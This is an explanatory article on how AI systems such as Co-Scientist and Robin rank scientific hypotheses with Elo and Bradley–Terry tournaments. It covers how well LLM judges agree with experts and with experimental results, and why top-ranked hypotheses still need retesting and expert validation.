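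In round one, the judge ranks the pocket hypothesis above the metal hypothesis, and the hinge hypothesis above the halves hypothesis. All the ratings are equal, so E is 0.5. Each winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points, and each loser loses 16.

In round two, the judge picks the pocket over the halves and the metal over the hinge. The pocket (1216) was rated above the halves (1184), so its E was 0.546 and it gains 32 × 0.454 = 14.5 points. The metal (1184) was rated below the hinge (1216), so its E was 0.454 and it gains 32 × 0.546 = 17.5 points.

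| Idea | Start | After round one | After round two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pocket | 1200 | 1216 | 1230.5 |
| Metal | 1200 | 1184 | 1201.5 |
| Hinge | 1200 | 1216 | 1198.5 |
| Halves | 1200 | 1184 | 1169.5 |

The metal and hinge ideas have one win each, and their Elo ratings differ by three points only because of the order of the rounds. If the judge had given the same four verdicts with the rounds swapped, both ideas would have finished on 1200. Small differences in Elo after a few comparisons therefore mean very little.

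The pocket hypothesis finished 61 points above the halves hypothesis. This large difference corresponds to a 59% chance that the judge would prefer the pocket hypothesis if it compared them again. The rating reflects only how this judge compared the hypothesis with these rivals, not the probability that plugging the pocket will block the enzyme.

Every rating point one idea gains comes from another, so the average stays at 1200 whether the four ideas are all excellent or all wrong. Even if all four are false, one still wins the tournament. Adding weak rivals would raise the winner's rating without making that idea any more likely to be true.

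An experiment can show that a Gaussian process is wrong. If it predicts that a compound will block 70%, with a standard deviation of 4, and the compound blocks 20%, the group knows that something is wrong with the model. But no assay result can contradict a rating of 1230. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of Google's Co-Scientist project, wants systems to recognise and report when they don't know something. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), he points to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and attaches a confidence estimate to each part of its prediction. The essay describes doing the same for open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem.

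### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist, which Google's researchers described in Nature on 19 May 2026, runs an Elo tournament as part of a larger process. The system consists of several agents built on Google's Gemini language model (Google DeepMind, *Co-Scientist*, 2026).

A scientist describes a research goal, and a supervisor agent breaks it into tasks and assigns them. The generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature and available data, and the proximity agent groups similar ones so that the collection covers a wider range of ideas. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.

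The ranking agent then runs the tournament by comparing hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through simulated debates between scientists, and updating their Elo ratings. The evolution agent refines and combines the top-rated hypotheses. Finally, the meta-review agent uses lessons from all the debates to improve the other agents' work and writes a research proposal for the scientist.

Most of the computation goes into checking the hypotheses against published work and databases such as ChEMBL (compounds) and UniProt (proteins). Separate software flags unethical research goals.

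Google DeepMind compares the tournament to AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its programs for playing Go and the video game StarCraft. The comparison makes Co-Scientist's rankings seem somewhat more reliable than they are. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a program that wins more games is better at Go. In Co-Scientist's tournament, another Gemini-based agent picks the winner, and it may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the hypothesis.

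Scientists set the goal for Co-Scientist, can steer it between rounds, and read the final proposal. They also decide what to test and arrange the experiments, so they are in the loop for every experiment. But Co-Scientist can explore thousands of directions, and scientists are out of the loop for most of those it discards.

The Google team first compared Co-Scientist's hypotheses with those of human experts and other language models. Assessors judged novelty and potential impact without knowing the source of each hypothesis, and Co-Scientist did well, according to *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug candidates* (2026), a trade-press report. The team and its collaborators then tested some of Co-Scientist's hypotheses in three areas of biology.

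The team asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts reviewed its proposals and chose the most promising, and the laboratory tested five drugs on cells. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026) reports that three acted against the leukaemia.

The system also nominated KIRA6 without further human input. This compound blocks an enzyme involved in cells' response to stress, and nobody had tested it against this leukaemia. It killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy control cells. This gap matters because many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, but a useful drug must also spare healthy ones. Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, describes the treatments as potentially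 beneficial in cell lines but still in need of rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, might contribute to fibrosis (scarring) of the liver. Co-Scientist suggested three types of protein to target. For comparison, Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher and co-author, chose two others after reviewing the literature.

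The researchers tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked scarring without poisoning the cells. One was vorinostat, which American regulators have already approved as a cancer treatment. The drug against the third target failed and was toxic. Neither of the drugs against Peltz's targets reduced scarring.

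Google DeepMind describes this as a contest that the AI won, but it involved only five targets. If two of them were always going to work and Co-Scientist's three had been drawn at random, there would have been a 30% chance that both were in its group. Guan and colleagues also write that Peltz selected two "other" targets. If he had already seen Co-Scientist's list, he could not have chosen the best ideas on it.

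José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of antibiotic-resistant bacteria spreads resistance between species. They hadn't yet published the answer when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024. Within two days it returned five explanations, ranked by priority. The first matched the team's finding that the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new hosts.

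This is a useful test of the ranking because Penadés already knew the right explanation and could see where it came on the list. But it is only one question, and his description of the problem may have made some explanations more likely than others.

### FutureHouse's Robin

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, appeared in Nature on the same day as Co-Scientist. Robin's developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness with few treatments. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the Nature paper, describes in detail how the system works.

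Robin ranked hypotheses twice. It first read 151 papers, proposed ten possible causes of the disease, and described a laboratory test for each. An LLM judge compared all 45 pairs. The winning approach was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris (phagocytosis). Robin then reviewed about 400 papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might encourage this process, and wrote a report on each.

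Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, so the judge compared a random 300 of them, an average of 20 comparisons per drug. It considered the scientific rationale, the drug's properties and the quality of the supporting studies. Robin turned the verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each drug a strength and assumes that

chance that drug 1 beats drug 2 = strength 1 / (strength 1 + strength 2)

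If drug 1 has a strength of 3 and drug 2 has a strength of 1, the judge should prefer drug 1 three times out of four. Elo's formula for the expected result is the same equation in different units. But Robin fits all the strengths together after the comparisons end, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter. In the enzyme example, the metal would rank above the hinge whichever round came first, because it beat the hinge directly and lost only to the unbeaten pocket.

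Like Elo ratings, Robin's strengths describe only one judge's preferences. Ghareeb and colleagues tried to make those preferences resemble a specialist's. They had experts compare pairs of drugs, and a second language model used the experts' choices to write the judge's instructions. About seven of the judge's top ten drugs were then also in the experts' top ten.

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's announcement (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), states that Robin generated all the hypotheses, experiment choices and data analyses autonomously, while people carried out the physical experiments. The paper on Robin describes a somewhat larger human role. Robin only outlined each experiment, so the researchers had to work out the practical details. They took drug concentrations from the literature, using the highest when there were several, and told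 Robin what kind of analysis to run. For one experiment, they also did the first stage of the data processing.

The researchers also changed the test. Robin had suggested using fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, which is roughly what the cells being tested normally clear away in a living eye. The researchers instead used beads that glow after a cell swallows them, because those were available. The substitution was sensible, but it made the experiment a less direct model of the disease.

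In the first round, a drug called Y-27632 made the cells swallow more beads. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment on the cells' gene activity, and it showed that the drug had roughly tripled the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats and may be relevant to the disease. Robin then used the first round's results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which is in the same class as Y-27632 and which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

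The size of ripasudil's effect is less clear. Robin's analysis found that the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The paper doesn't explain the gap. It describes the two methods as similar, except that the human analysis also corrected for background glow, which made little difference. The Nature version reports a 1.89-fold increase, according to *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents*.

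In a May 2026 update, Rodriques and colleagues report further validation in human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001, which affects the cells' daily rhythm. The evidence still comes from cells in a dish, and nobody has shown that either drug slows vision loss.

Robin also built on existing knowledge. Ghareeb and colleagues traced its choice of Y-27632 to a single paper, which had already shown that the drug helped sluggish human retinal cells clear debris. In a commentary published with the two Nature papers, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine writes that the hypotheses that held up mostly recombine known facts. This can be very valuable, because a useful fact may go unnoticed in the literature for years. It also means that the successes provide little evidence of how well an LLM judge would rank an idea without precedent.

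### The candidates that nobody tested

Both teams took their candidates from shortlists. This makes sense for finding drugs, since no one wants to spend money on the worst ideas, but it leaves a large gap in the evidence about the ranking.

Three of Co-Scientist's five leukaemia drugs succeeded, but this doesn't show whether the ranking helped, because the laboratory didn't also test drugs from the bottom of the list. If it had tested five of those and none had worked, the ranking would look impressive, but if three had worked, the ranking would have added nothing. Experts also chose which proposals to pursue, so it's unclear how much of the success was due to the algorithm's ranking and how much to their choices.

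Robin has the same problem, and even the number of drugs tested is unclear. In their paper, Ghareeb and colleagues say they tested the top five candidates in the first round, one of which was a pair of drugs, but Rodriques and colleagues say ten. The paper's list of materials names 21 compounds, which would fit ten candidates in each round better than five in the first and ten in the second. AACR says experts judged which of Robin's hypotheses were most feasible, but the paper says the researchers took the top of the list. An outsider who wants to calculate Robin's success rate therefore can't be sure how many drugs to count or how people chose them.

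An acquisition rule such as GP-UCB avoids some of this difficulty because it tests uncertain candidates. The chemistry group would make compound C even though the model predicted only 40%, and a result of 85% would show that the model had undervalued that kind of compound. A tournament that sends only its winners to the laboratory has no such check, so if the judge consistently underrates a good type of idea, no experiment will expose the mistake. Adding a few drugs from the bottom of Robin's list to its second round of ten would probably have taken little extra work and would have given the first direct evidence of how well the drugs rejected by the judge perform.

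## Do AI rankings agree with experts and with experiments?

A laboratory can check a ranking of hypotheses by asking specialists which ones they prefer, or by running experiments to see which ones succeed. Asking specialists is faster and cheaper, so many studies do only that. But the two checks can give different results, because specialists sometimes favour an idea that then fails.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of hypothesis pairs that the AI puts in the same order as the expert or the experimental results. Guessing would score 50%. Rank correlation measures how closely two complete orderings match. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. One common version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

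The LLM judge in the enzyme tournament ranked the four ideas pocket, metal, hinge, halves. Suppose a chemist ranks them pocket, hinge, metal, halves. The judge and the chemist agree on five of the six pairs, so the pairwise accuracy is 83% and tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. When there are no ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + tau) / 2, so agreement on 61% of pairs is the same as a tau of 0.22.

### What thousands of scientists thought

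In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate AI hypotheses about their own work. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's research puzzle and its background, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from that material alone.

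Each author rated five of these proposals for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and also rated how willing they would be to pursue each one. After discarding careless answers, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. These raters were unusually well informed because each had just written a paper on the puzzle that the proposals addressed.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web, then rated the hypotheses using the same instructions. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The scientists marked weak ideas harshly, while the three LLM judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Encouraging the judges to use the extremes barely widened the spread of their ratings.

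Bao and colleagues also tested the judges on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which a scientist had preferred one hypothesis to the other. When they derived each judge's preference from its separate ratings of the two hypotheses, it matched the scientist's in only 30–55% of pairs. The rates below 50% are probably due more to ties than to opposite preferences, since a judge that gives both hypotheses a 7 has no preference to match the scientist's.

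Asking the judges directly which hypothesis was better, as Co-Scientist and Robin do, raised their accuracy to 53–61%. But the judges' preferences changed when the question was reworded in a logically equivalent way. Simpler measures of novelty, such as counting the word sequences in a hypothesis that don't appear in the background, did little better than chance.

Human authors proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent, in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 91% of the cases where the human authors proposed a null, no model did. This limits any ranking that follows, because the chemistry group's judge can't rank "removing the metal makes no difference" first if no model has suggested it.

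The other meaning concerns the judges, which rarely reject a weak idea. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The survey can't show whether this preference is mistaken, because the scientists rated only the AI hypotheses. In a list containing both AI and human ideas, the preference would push the human ones down.

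Agreement improved when Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. Its biology version matched those preferences in 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Some of the poor agreement therefore seems to come from using general-purpose models that haven't been trained on what scientists in a field value.

### More favourable results

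Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement in *Before the Action*. Their benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases from research papers, accident reports, financial filings and similar documents. Software removes the conclusions from each document, and language models propose hypotheses from what remains. An LLM judge compares two models' hypotheses for the same case twice, with the order swapped the second time. A version of the Bradley–Terry method that Robin uses turns the verdicts into a ranking of the models.

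Experts in finance, social science and biomedicine judged 1,500 pairs of answers. Their ranking of 16 competitors agreed with the AI judge's with a tau of 0.90, meaning that the two rankings put about 95% of pairs of competitors in the same order. Tau was 0.97 in finance and 0.85 in social science but only 0.53 in biomedicine. The experts and the judge chose the same top three in biomedicine, but the judge ranked the experts' sixth-place model fifteenth.

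Zhong and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the lower biomedical figure, but chance may be part of it. The experts' win rates in that field, such as 90.9%, 81.8% and 5.9%, are consistent with only ten to twenty matches per model, which would make the experts' own ranking unstable.

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with experts on individual ideas. InsightPro is a database of condensed findings from AI papers that helps language models propose research. Three experts scored 72 ideas from six systems without knowing which system produced each one. All six systems used GPT-6 Astra to write the ideas, so a judge's preference for one model's style could not favour any system.

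Averaged over six qualities, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of the weakest judge tested, Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43. Astra seems to be in the same range as a human expert, but 72 ideas are too few to tell which is better, since the 95% confidence interval for Astra's correlation is roughly 0.42 to 0.72.

Soundness, meaning whether an idea's argument holds together, was the exception. Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another, and the experts also agreed with one another least on this quality. A possible reason is that soundness scores may depend on how much detail the write-up gives. When Liu and colleagues expanded short idea cards into full research plans without changing the central idea, the average soundness score for one version of their system rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out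 of 5, while scores for the idea's contribution hardly changed.

A more complete argument may deserve a higher mark, but uneven write-ups can distort a ranking. If the chemistry group's system writes three pages about the pocket idea and one paragraph about the metal idea, the judge may rate the pocket idea as sounder because its write-up is longer.

### Similar scores in a different order

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 one-page proposals on AI research from 35 student teams, some of which worked with an AI system. Human reviewers and four language models scored each proposal out of five and ranked the proposals that addressed the same question.

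GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the human panel's average than an individual reviewer's were, differing by 0.48 points compared with 0.57. But its rankings matched the panel's less well, with a tau of 0.42 compared with 0.57 for an individual reviewer. It picked the panel's favourite proposal for 55% of the questions, compared with 70% for a reviewer.

The human figures probably make the reviewers look somewhat better than they are, because the panel's average appears to include the marks of the reviewer being compared with it. Even so, the results show that a judge can give realistic marks and still be useless for ranking. If the panel gives three proposals 3, 3.5 and 4, a judge that gives them all 3.5 is off by only a third of a point on average but doesn't identify the best one. One of the four models, Qwen 2.5 72B, came close to this. Its scores were about as close to the panel's as a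 reviewer's were, but its rankings had a tau of 0.02.

GPT-4.1 also scored the AI-assisted proposals higher, at 3.90 on average against 3.76 for the others, while the human panel gave both groups 3.6. This fits the preference for AI hypotheses that Bao and colleagues found, but it isn't conclusive. The difference between the model's preference and the panel's fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The two groups addressed the same question in only one case out of 20, so differences in topic may explain GPT-4.1's higher scores.

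### Why the studies differ

| Study | What the judge ranked | Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement among people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bao and colleagues | Single hypotheses about one puzzle | Three models, asked directly | 53–61% of pairs | 61% of pairs (conference reviewers) |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 competitors, over many cases | Seed 2.0 Pro | Tau 0.90 (about 95% of pairs) | Not reported |
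| Liu and colleagues | 72 single ideas | GPT-6 Astra | Correlation 0.59 | Correlation 0.57 |
| Chen and colleagues | 70 single proposals | GPT-4.1 | Tau 0.42 | Tau 0.57 (reviewer against panel) |

Agreement differs most between ranking whole systems and ranking single ideas. Zhong and colleagues repeated their tournament with a second LLM judge. The two judges gave the same verdict in only 66% of matches, yet their final rankings correlated at 0.92 because many of the disagreements cancelled out.

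Suppose a judge prefers the better system's answer in 60% of cases and its mistakes are independent. After 100 cases, it has about a 97% chance of picking the better system. But the chemistry group has only one question, whether to try the pocket or the metal, and the judge still has only a 60% chance of getting that right.

More matches improve the accuracy of a single idea's ranking much less than that of a system's. Robin's judge compared each drug with about 20 others, which reduces the effect of an odd verdict. But if the judge wrongly classifies a drug as toxic, it will repeat that mistake in every comparison. HypoArena's tau of 0.90 is therefore good evidence that LLM judges can help a laboratory choose a hypothesis generator, but much weaker evidence that they can choose a hypothesis.

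Newer models have also overtaken the ones Bao and colleagues tested, and in InsightPro's comparison the stronger judges agreed better with experts. A current model would therefore probably score above 61% on the scientists' pairs. It is hard to guess how far above, because Liu and colleagues' study used a different field as well as a different model. Their ideas were all about AI research, while most of Bao and colleagues' hypotheses came from biology and medicine.

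The difficulty also depends on what is being compared. HypoArena's competitors ranged from very strong to very weak, so they were easier to rank. Bao and colleagues used pairs of competing answers to one puzzle, and a single scientist decided which was better. This task is harder but closer to what a laboratory needs from a ranking.

### Measuring a model's confidence

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) measured how predictable each hypothesis was to a language model, whereas the judges above all stated their preferences in words. The study used 1,323 published papers from 12 disciplines, each paired with its real hypothesis and 15 incorrect alternatives.

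A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Rajwal and colleagues gave the model a paper's background and research question, followed by one candidate hypothesis of n tokens, and calculated

surprise = −(1/n) × sum of log(probability of each token in the hypothesis)

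The candidate with the lowest surprise ranked first. A second version used the raw logits. Across seven small and medium-sized open models, the two versions together put the real hypothesis first 33.0% of the time. GPT-5, asked to read all 16 candidates and list its top five, put the real one first 16.6% of the time. Guessing would put it first about 6% of the time.

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, had the highest score, 53.1%. But this was the best of 14 combinations of model and scoring method, picked after the results were in, so it probably overstates how well that combination would do on new papers.

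It's also unclear what the method detects. Experts wrote the real hypotheses, which may read more naturally than the alternatives, and a model that predicts text would detect this difference. The smallest model's success makes this explanation more plausible, since that model is unlikely to have the most scientific knowledge. GPT-5 was also tested with only one prompt and no pairwise comparisons, so the results provide little evidence about a tournament like Co-Scientist's. Rajwal and colleagues plan to repeat the test with unpublished hypotheses ranked by experts, which would remove some of these doubts.

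### Predicting what happens

Experts' opinions of a research idea can change once someone has carried it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the results.

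Before anyone tried the ideas, the model's scored higher than the experts'. Afterwards, scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas, and the lead disappeared. The final scores were still opinions, but the reviewers could now see whether the method had worked. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the drop may be smaller for newer models. Liu and colleagues haven't carried out InsightPro's ideas, so nobody knows whether the ones that Astra and the experts rated highly would still score well after being tried.

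*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with experimental results rather than with opinions. It used 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025, later than the tested models' training data. Language models and human experts read about each set-up and predicted the result by choosing from a list, describing it or giving a number.

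The models were right 14–26% of the time and the experts about 20%. Background notes that specialists picked from earlier papers raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points. Notes the models wrote for themselves often lowered their accuracy.

The experts' one large advantage over the models was that they could tell which of their predictions were likely to be right. Experts and models also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they considered least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how they rated predictability or their own confidence.

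Knowing which predictions are reliable may matter more to a laboratory than average accuracy. A chemist who is right one time in five but can pick out the safe predictions can spare the group more experiments than a model that is right one time in four but equally confident about everything. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may have narrowed this gap.

A model tested on published results may also have seen the answers already. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) describes a growing collection of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine that keeps each outcome hidden until the model has committed to a prediction. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The task resembles choosing the next compound in a self-driving laboratory.

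Models do better at predicting the results of AI research, where experiments are quick and outcomes are easy to score. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a model can tell which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark. Training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 20% to 77%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the low starting figure exaggerates the improvement, but 77% is still well above chance, and it is measured against actual benchmark results.

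*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose a whole series of experiments. For each of eight AI research problems, a model or a human expert decided what to try, a separate coding agent ran the experiment, and the model or expert used the result to choose the next one. The models and experts had the same coding agent and up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

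The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match an expert result that took 40. The lead could be slight or very large, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of the model's attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The results of *TasteVal* and *SciPredict* are compatible, because a model in *TasteVal* could make a poor first choice, see the result and correct itself many times within its budget, while a model in *SciPredict* had one chance. The chemistry group's setup is between the two, because its robot returns a measurement after each synthesis, but a round may take a day and use up material. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, so their result is a better guide to fast, cheap experiments than to a clinical trial.

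### When experts disagree or do worse

Bao and colleagues examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions to set a human standard for their LLM judges. Independent reviewers agreed on which of two submissions was better only 61% of the time. The best LLM judge, asked directly, matched the scientists' preferences on novelty and probability at the same rate. The tasks differ, but this suggests that a large part of the judges' apparent error is disagreement between people.

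It also limits what agreement with experts can prove. For example, we could compare three judges with an expert who picks the better of two hypotheses 60% of the time.

| Judge | Picks the better hypothesis | Agrees with the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 100% | 60% |
| As good as the expert, with independent mistakes | 60% | 52% |
| Copies the expert | 60% | 100% |

The judge that copies specialists scores highest on agreement, although the perfect judge is far more useful. Researchers who measure only agreement would therefore choose the wrong judge. They can find one that imitates specialists cheaply, but they need data on outcomes to find one that does better than the specialists.

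Experts' preferences also have biases that a judge could learn. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, even though they rated them no less novel, feasible or probable. The scientists all knew the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their answers. A judge trained on such preferences might steer a field towards what its members already do.

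How a laboratory should handle a disagreement depends on its subject. If a chemist and an algorithm disagree about whether compound C will block the enzyme, the group can make the compound and test it. Such tests are especially useful because they also show whose predictions deserve more trust. But no assay will settle a disagreement between two chemists about whether the enzyme is worth studying. Averaging their scores would hide the disagreement, so the group should see both opinions and decide what it values.

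When a model has a better record than the experts, as in *TasteVal*, letting an expert overrule its choice of experiment could make the choices worse on average. The expert may still have good reasons to stop an experiment, such as a hazard that isn't reflected in the score. But experts who claim to choose better than the model should have a record of past predictions to support the claim, and few laboratories keep one for their staff.

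*SciPredict* suggests giving experts the more specific job of sorting predictions by how far to rely on them. The chemistry group could ask its specialists which of the algorithm's predictions are safe enough to build on and which need an early test. The group would still need to check some of the "safe" ones, because experts mispredicted about one in five of even the results they considered most predictable.

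## Why does a highly ranked hypothesis still need expert validation?

A ranking can be much better than chance and still put mostly false hypotheses at the top, because true hypotheses are rare. Suppose the chemistry group's system proposes 1,000 compounds, of which 20 would block the enzyme, a base rate of 2%. The ranking software flags 80% of the compounds that work and 5% of those that don't. The group then tests the flagged compounds with an assay that detects 90% of working compounds but gives a positive result for 10% of the rest.

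| Stage | Compounds that work | Compounds that don't | Share that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All proposals | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After the ranking | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| After the assay | 14.4 | 4.9 | 75% |

Three-quarters of the flagged compounds are inactive, because the ranking flags 5% of the 980 inactive compounds (49) and 80% of the 20 active ones (16). The ranking is still useful. If the group skipped the ranking and ran the assay on all 1,000 compounds, it would get 18 real hits and 98 false ones, so only 16% of its hits would be real. Even with both steps, a group that announced all of its roughly 19 hits would be wrong about five of them.

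The calculation is quicker with odds, using a form of Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a positive if true / chance of a positive if false)

The odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The ranking multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, and the assay multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. The result is 144 to 49, or about 3 to 1.

The starting odds matter as much as the tests. With the same ranking and assay, 22% of the compounds on the final list would work if only 2 of the original 1,000 did, compared with 94% if 100 did. Researchers rarely know the starting odds. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, told Scientific American that "we fail 90 percent of the time". That figure presumably describes experiments that someone had already judged worth running, so the base rate for untested ideas may be lower than 10%.

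The multiplication also assumes that the assay's errors are unrelated to the ranking's. Some compounds glow by themselves, and an assay that measures light can register that glow as activity. If the ranking software was trained on old results from the same assay, it will tend to favour glowing compounds. If the assay then gives a positive result for 40% of the flagged duds instead of 10%, the share of positive results that are real hits falls from 75% to 42%.

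A different kind of test with the same error rates as the original assay, but unrelated mistakes, would raise the share of hits that are real from 75% to 96%. Repeating the original assay wouldn't help, because the same compounds would glow again.

### The top score is usually too high

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, because measurement error helped put it on top. Suppose the group measures 100 compounds that block 40% of the enzyme's activity on average. The real differences between compounds have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and so does the measurement error. If both follow a bell curve, the top score will be about 75% on average, but the compound with that score will really block only about 58%, so its real lead over the average compound is half its measured lead.

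The general rule is

real lead = apparent lead × real variance / (real variance + error variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here the fraction is 100 / 200, or one half. If the error had a standard deviation of 5 points, four-fifths of the apparent lead would be real. If it had one of 20 points, only a fifth would be.

Screening more compounds finds a better one, but it also widens the gap between the top compound's score and its true strength. With 10,000 compounds instead of 100, the top score would average about 94% and that compound's true strength about 67%. The group would have gained nine points of real blocking but might think it had gained nineteen.

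The group can easily correct for this without a specialist by measuring the winner again and using only the new reading, because luck in the first measurement doesn't carry over to the second. A Gaussian process that fits the data well already makes roughly this correction, since it pulls an extreme reading back towards the results for similar compounds. Raw readings and an LLM judge's scores aren't adjusted in this way.

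### When the score measures a stand-in

Retesting can't help if the test measures the wrong thing. The group's assay shows how well a compound blocks purified enzyme in a dish, but the group wants a drug that stops an infection. A compound that blocks the enzyme perfectly may never get inside a living bacterium. Most rankings rely on an indirect measure like this, because a group that could easily measure the result it wants would rank by that instead.

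The best-documented case comes from the A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley that later ran the battery campaign. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. An algorithm kept compounds that were stable or nearly stable according to calculations and that didn't appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of crystals that people have made. Szymanski and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

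Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses proposed the recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and took an X-ray pattern of each product, and software worked out what the product contained. The aim was for the target compound to make up more than half of the powder. If it didn't, an algorithm changed the ingredients or temperature for the next attempt. The laboratory tested 355 recipes. People later reground and reheated some of the failures, which added two compounds for a total of 43.

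The process used stand-ins for three different questions.

| Question | Stand-in | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a furnace make this compound? | Its computed stability | Stability doesn't guarantee that the reaction will get there |
| Did the robots make it? | How well its calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one | Other compounds can fit as well |
| Is it new? | Its absence from the ICSD | Many known compounds aren't in the ICSD |

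Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between a target's computed stability and whether the robots could make it, so the stability score didn't help in choosing among the 58 targets. The score could still be useful for ruling out compounds, but the study didn't test this because nobody tried to make the ones that scored badly.

The score is calculated for absolute zero, but the robots heated their samples in a furnace for a few hours. Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow. In three others, the calculation was probably wrong. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced another lanthanum manganese oxide, LaMnO₃, which the calculations rated as highly unstable. A chemist who knows these oxides would distrust that rating, because other laboratories have made LaMnO₃ many times.

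### How an X-ray pattern can mislead

The atoms in a crystal form a repeating arrangement, so a powdered crystal reflects X-rays strongly at certain angles. A detector records these reflections as a row of peaks. The angles depend on the distances between layers of atoms, and the heights of the peaks depend partly on how many electrons the atoms have. A mixture produces the peaks of all its ingredients, overlaid in one pattern.

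To identify a powder, an analyst guesses which crystals it contains and calculates the diffraction pattern they should produce. In Rietveld refinement, the analyst then adjusts details such as the spacings and proportions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Software can do the adjusting and report the remaining mismatch as a single number, but a wrong initial guess can also fit well.

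The most common problem at the A-Lab involved how metals share positions in a crystal. If magnesium and nickel can occupy the same kind of position, each metal has its own fixed positions in an ordered crystal, while the two are scattered over the same positions at random in a disordered one. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures because its calculations can't represent a position that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. Furnaces often produce disordered crystals, so the database can list a compound as theoretical even when chemists have been making its disordered version for decades.

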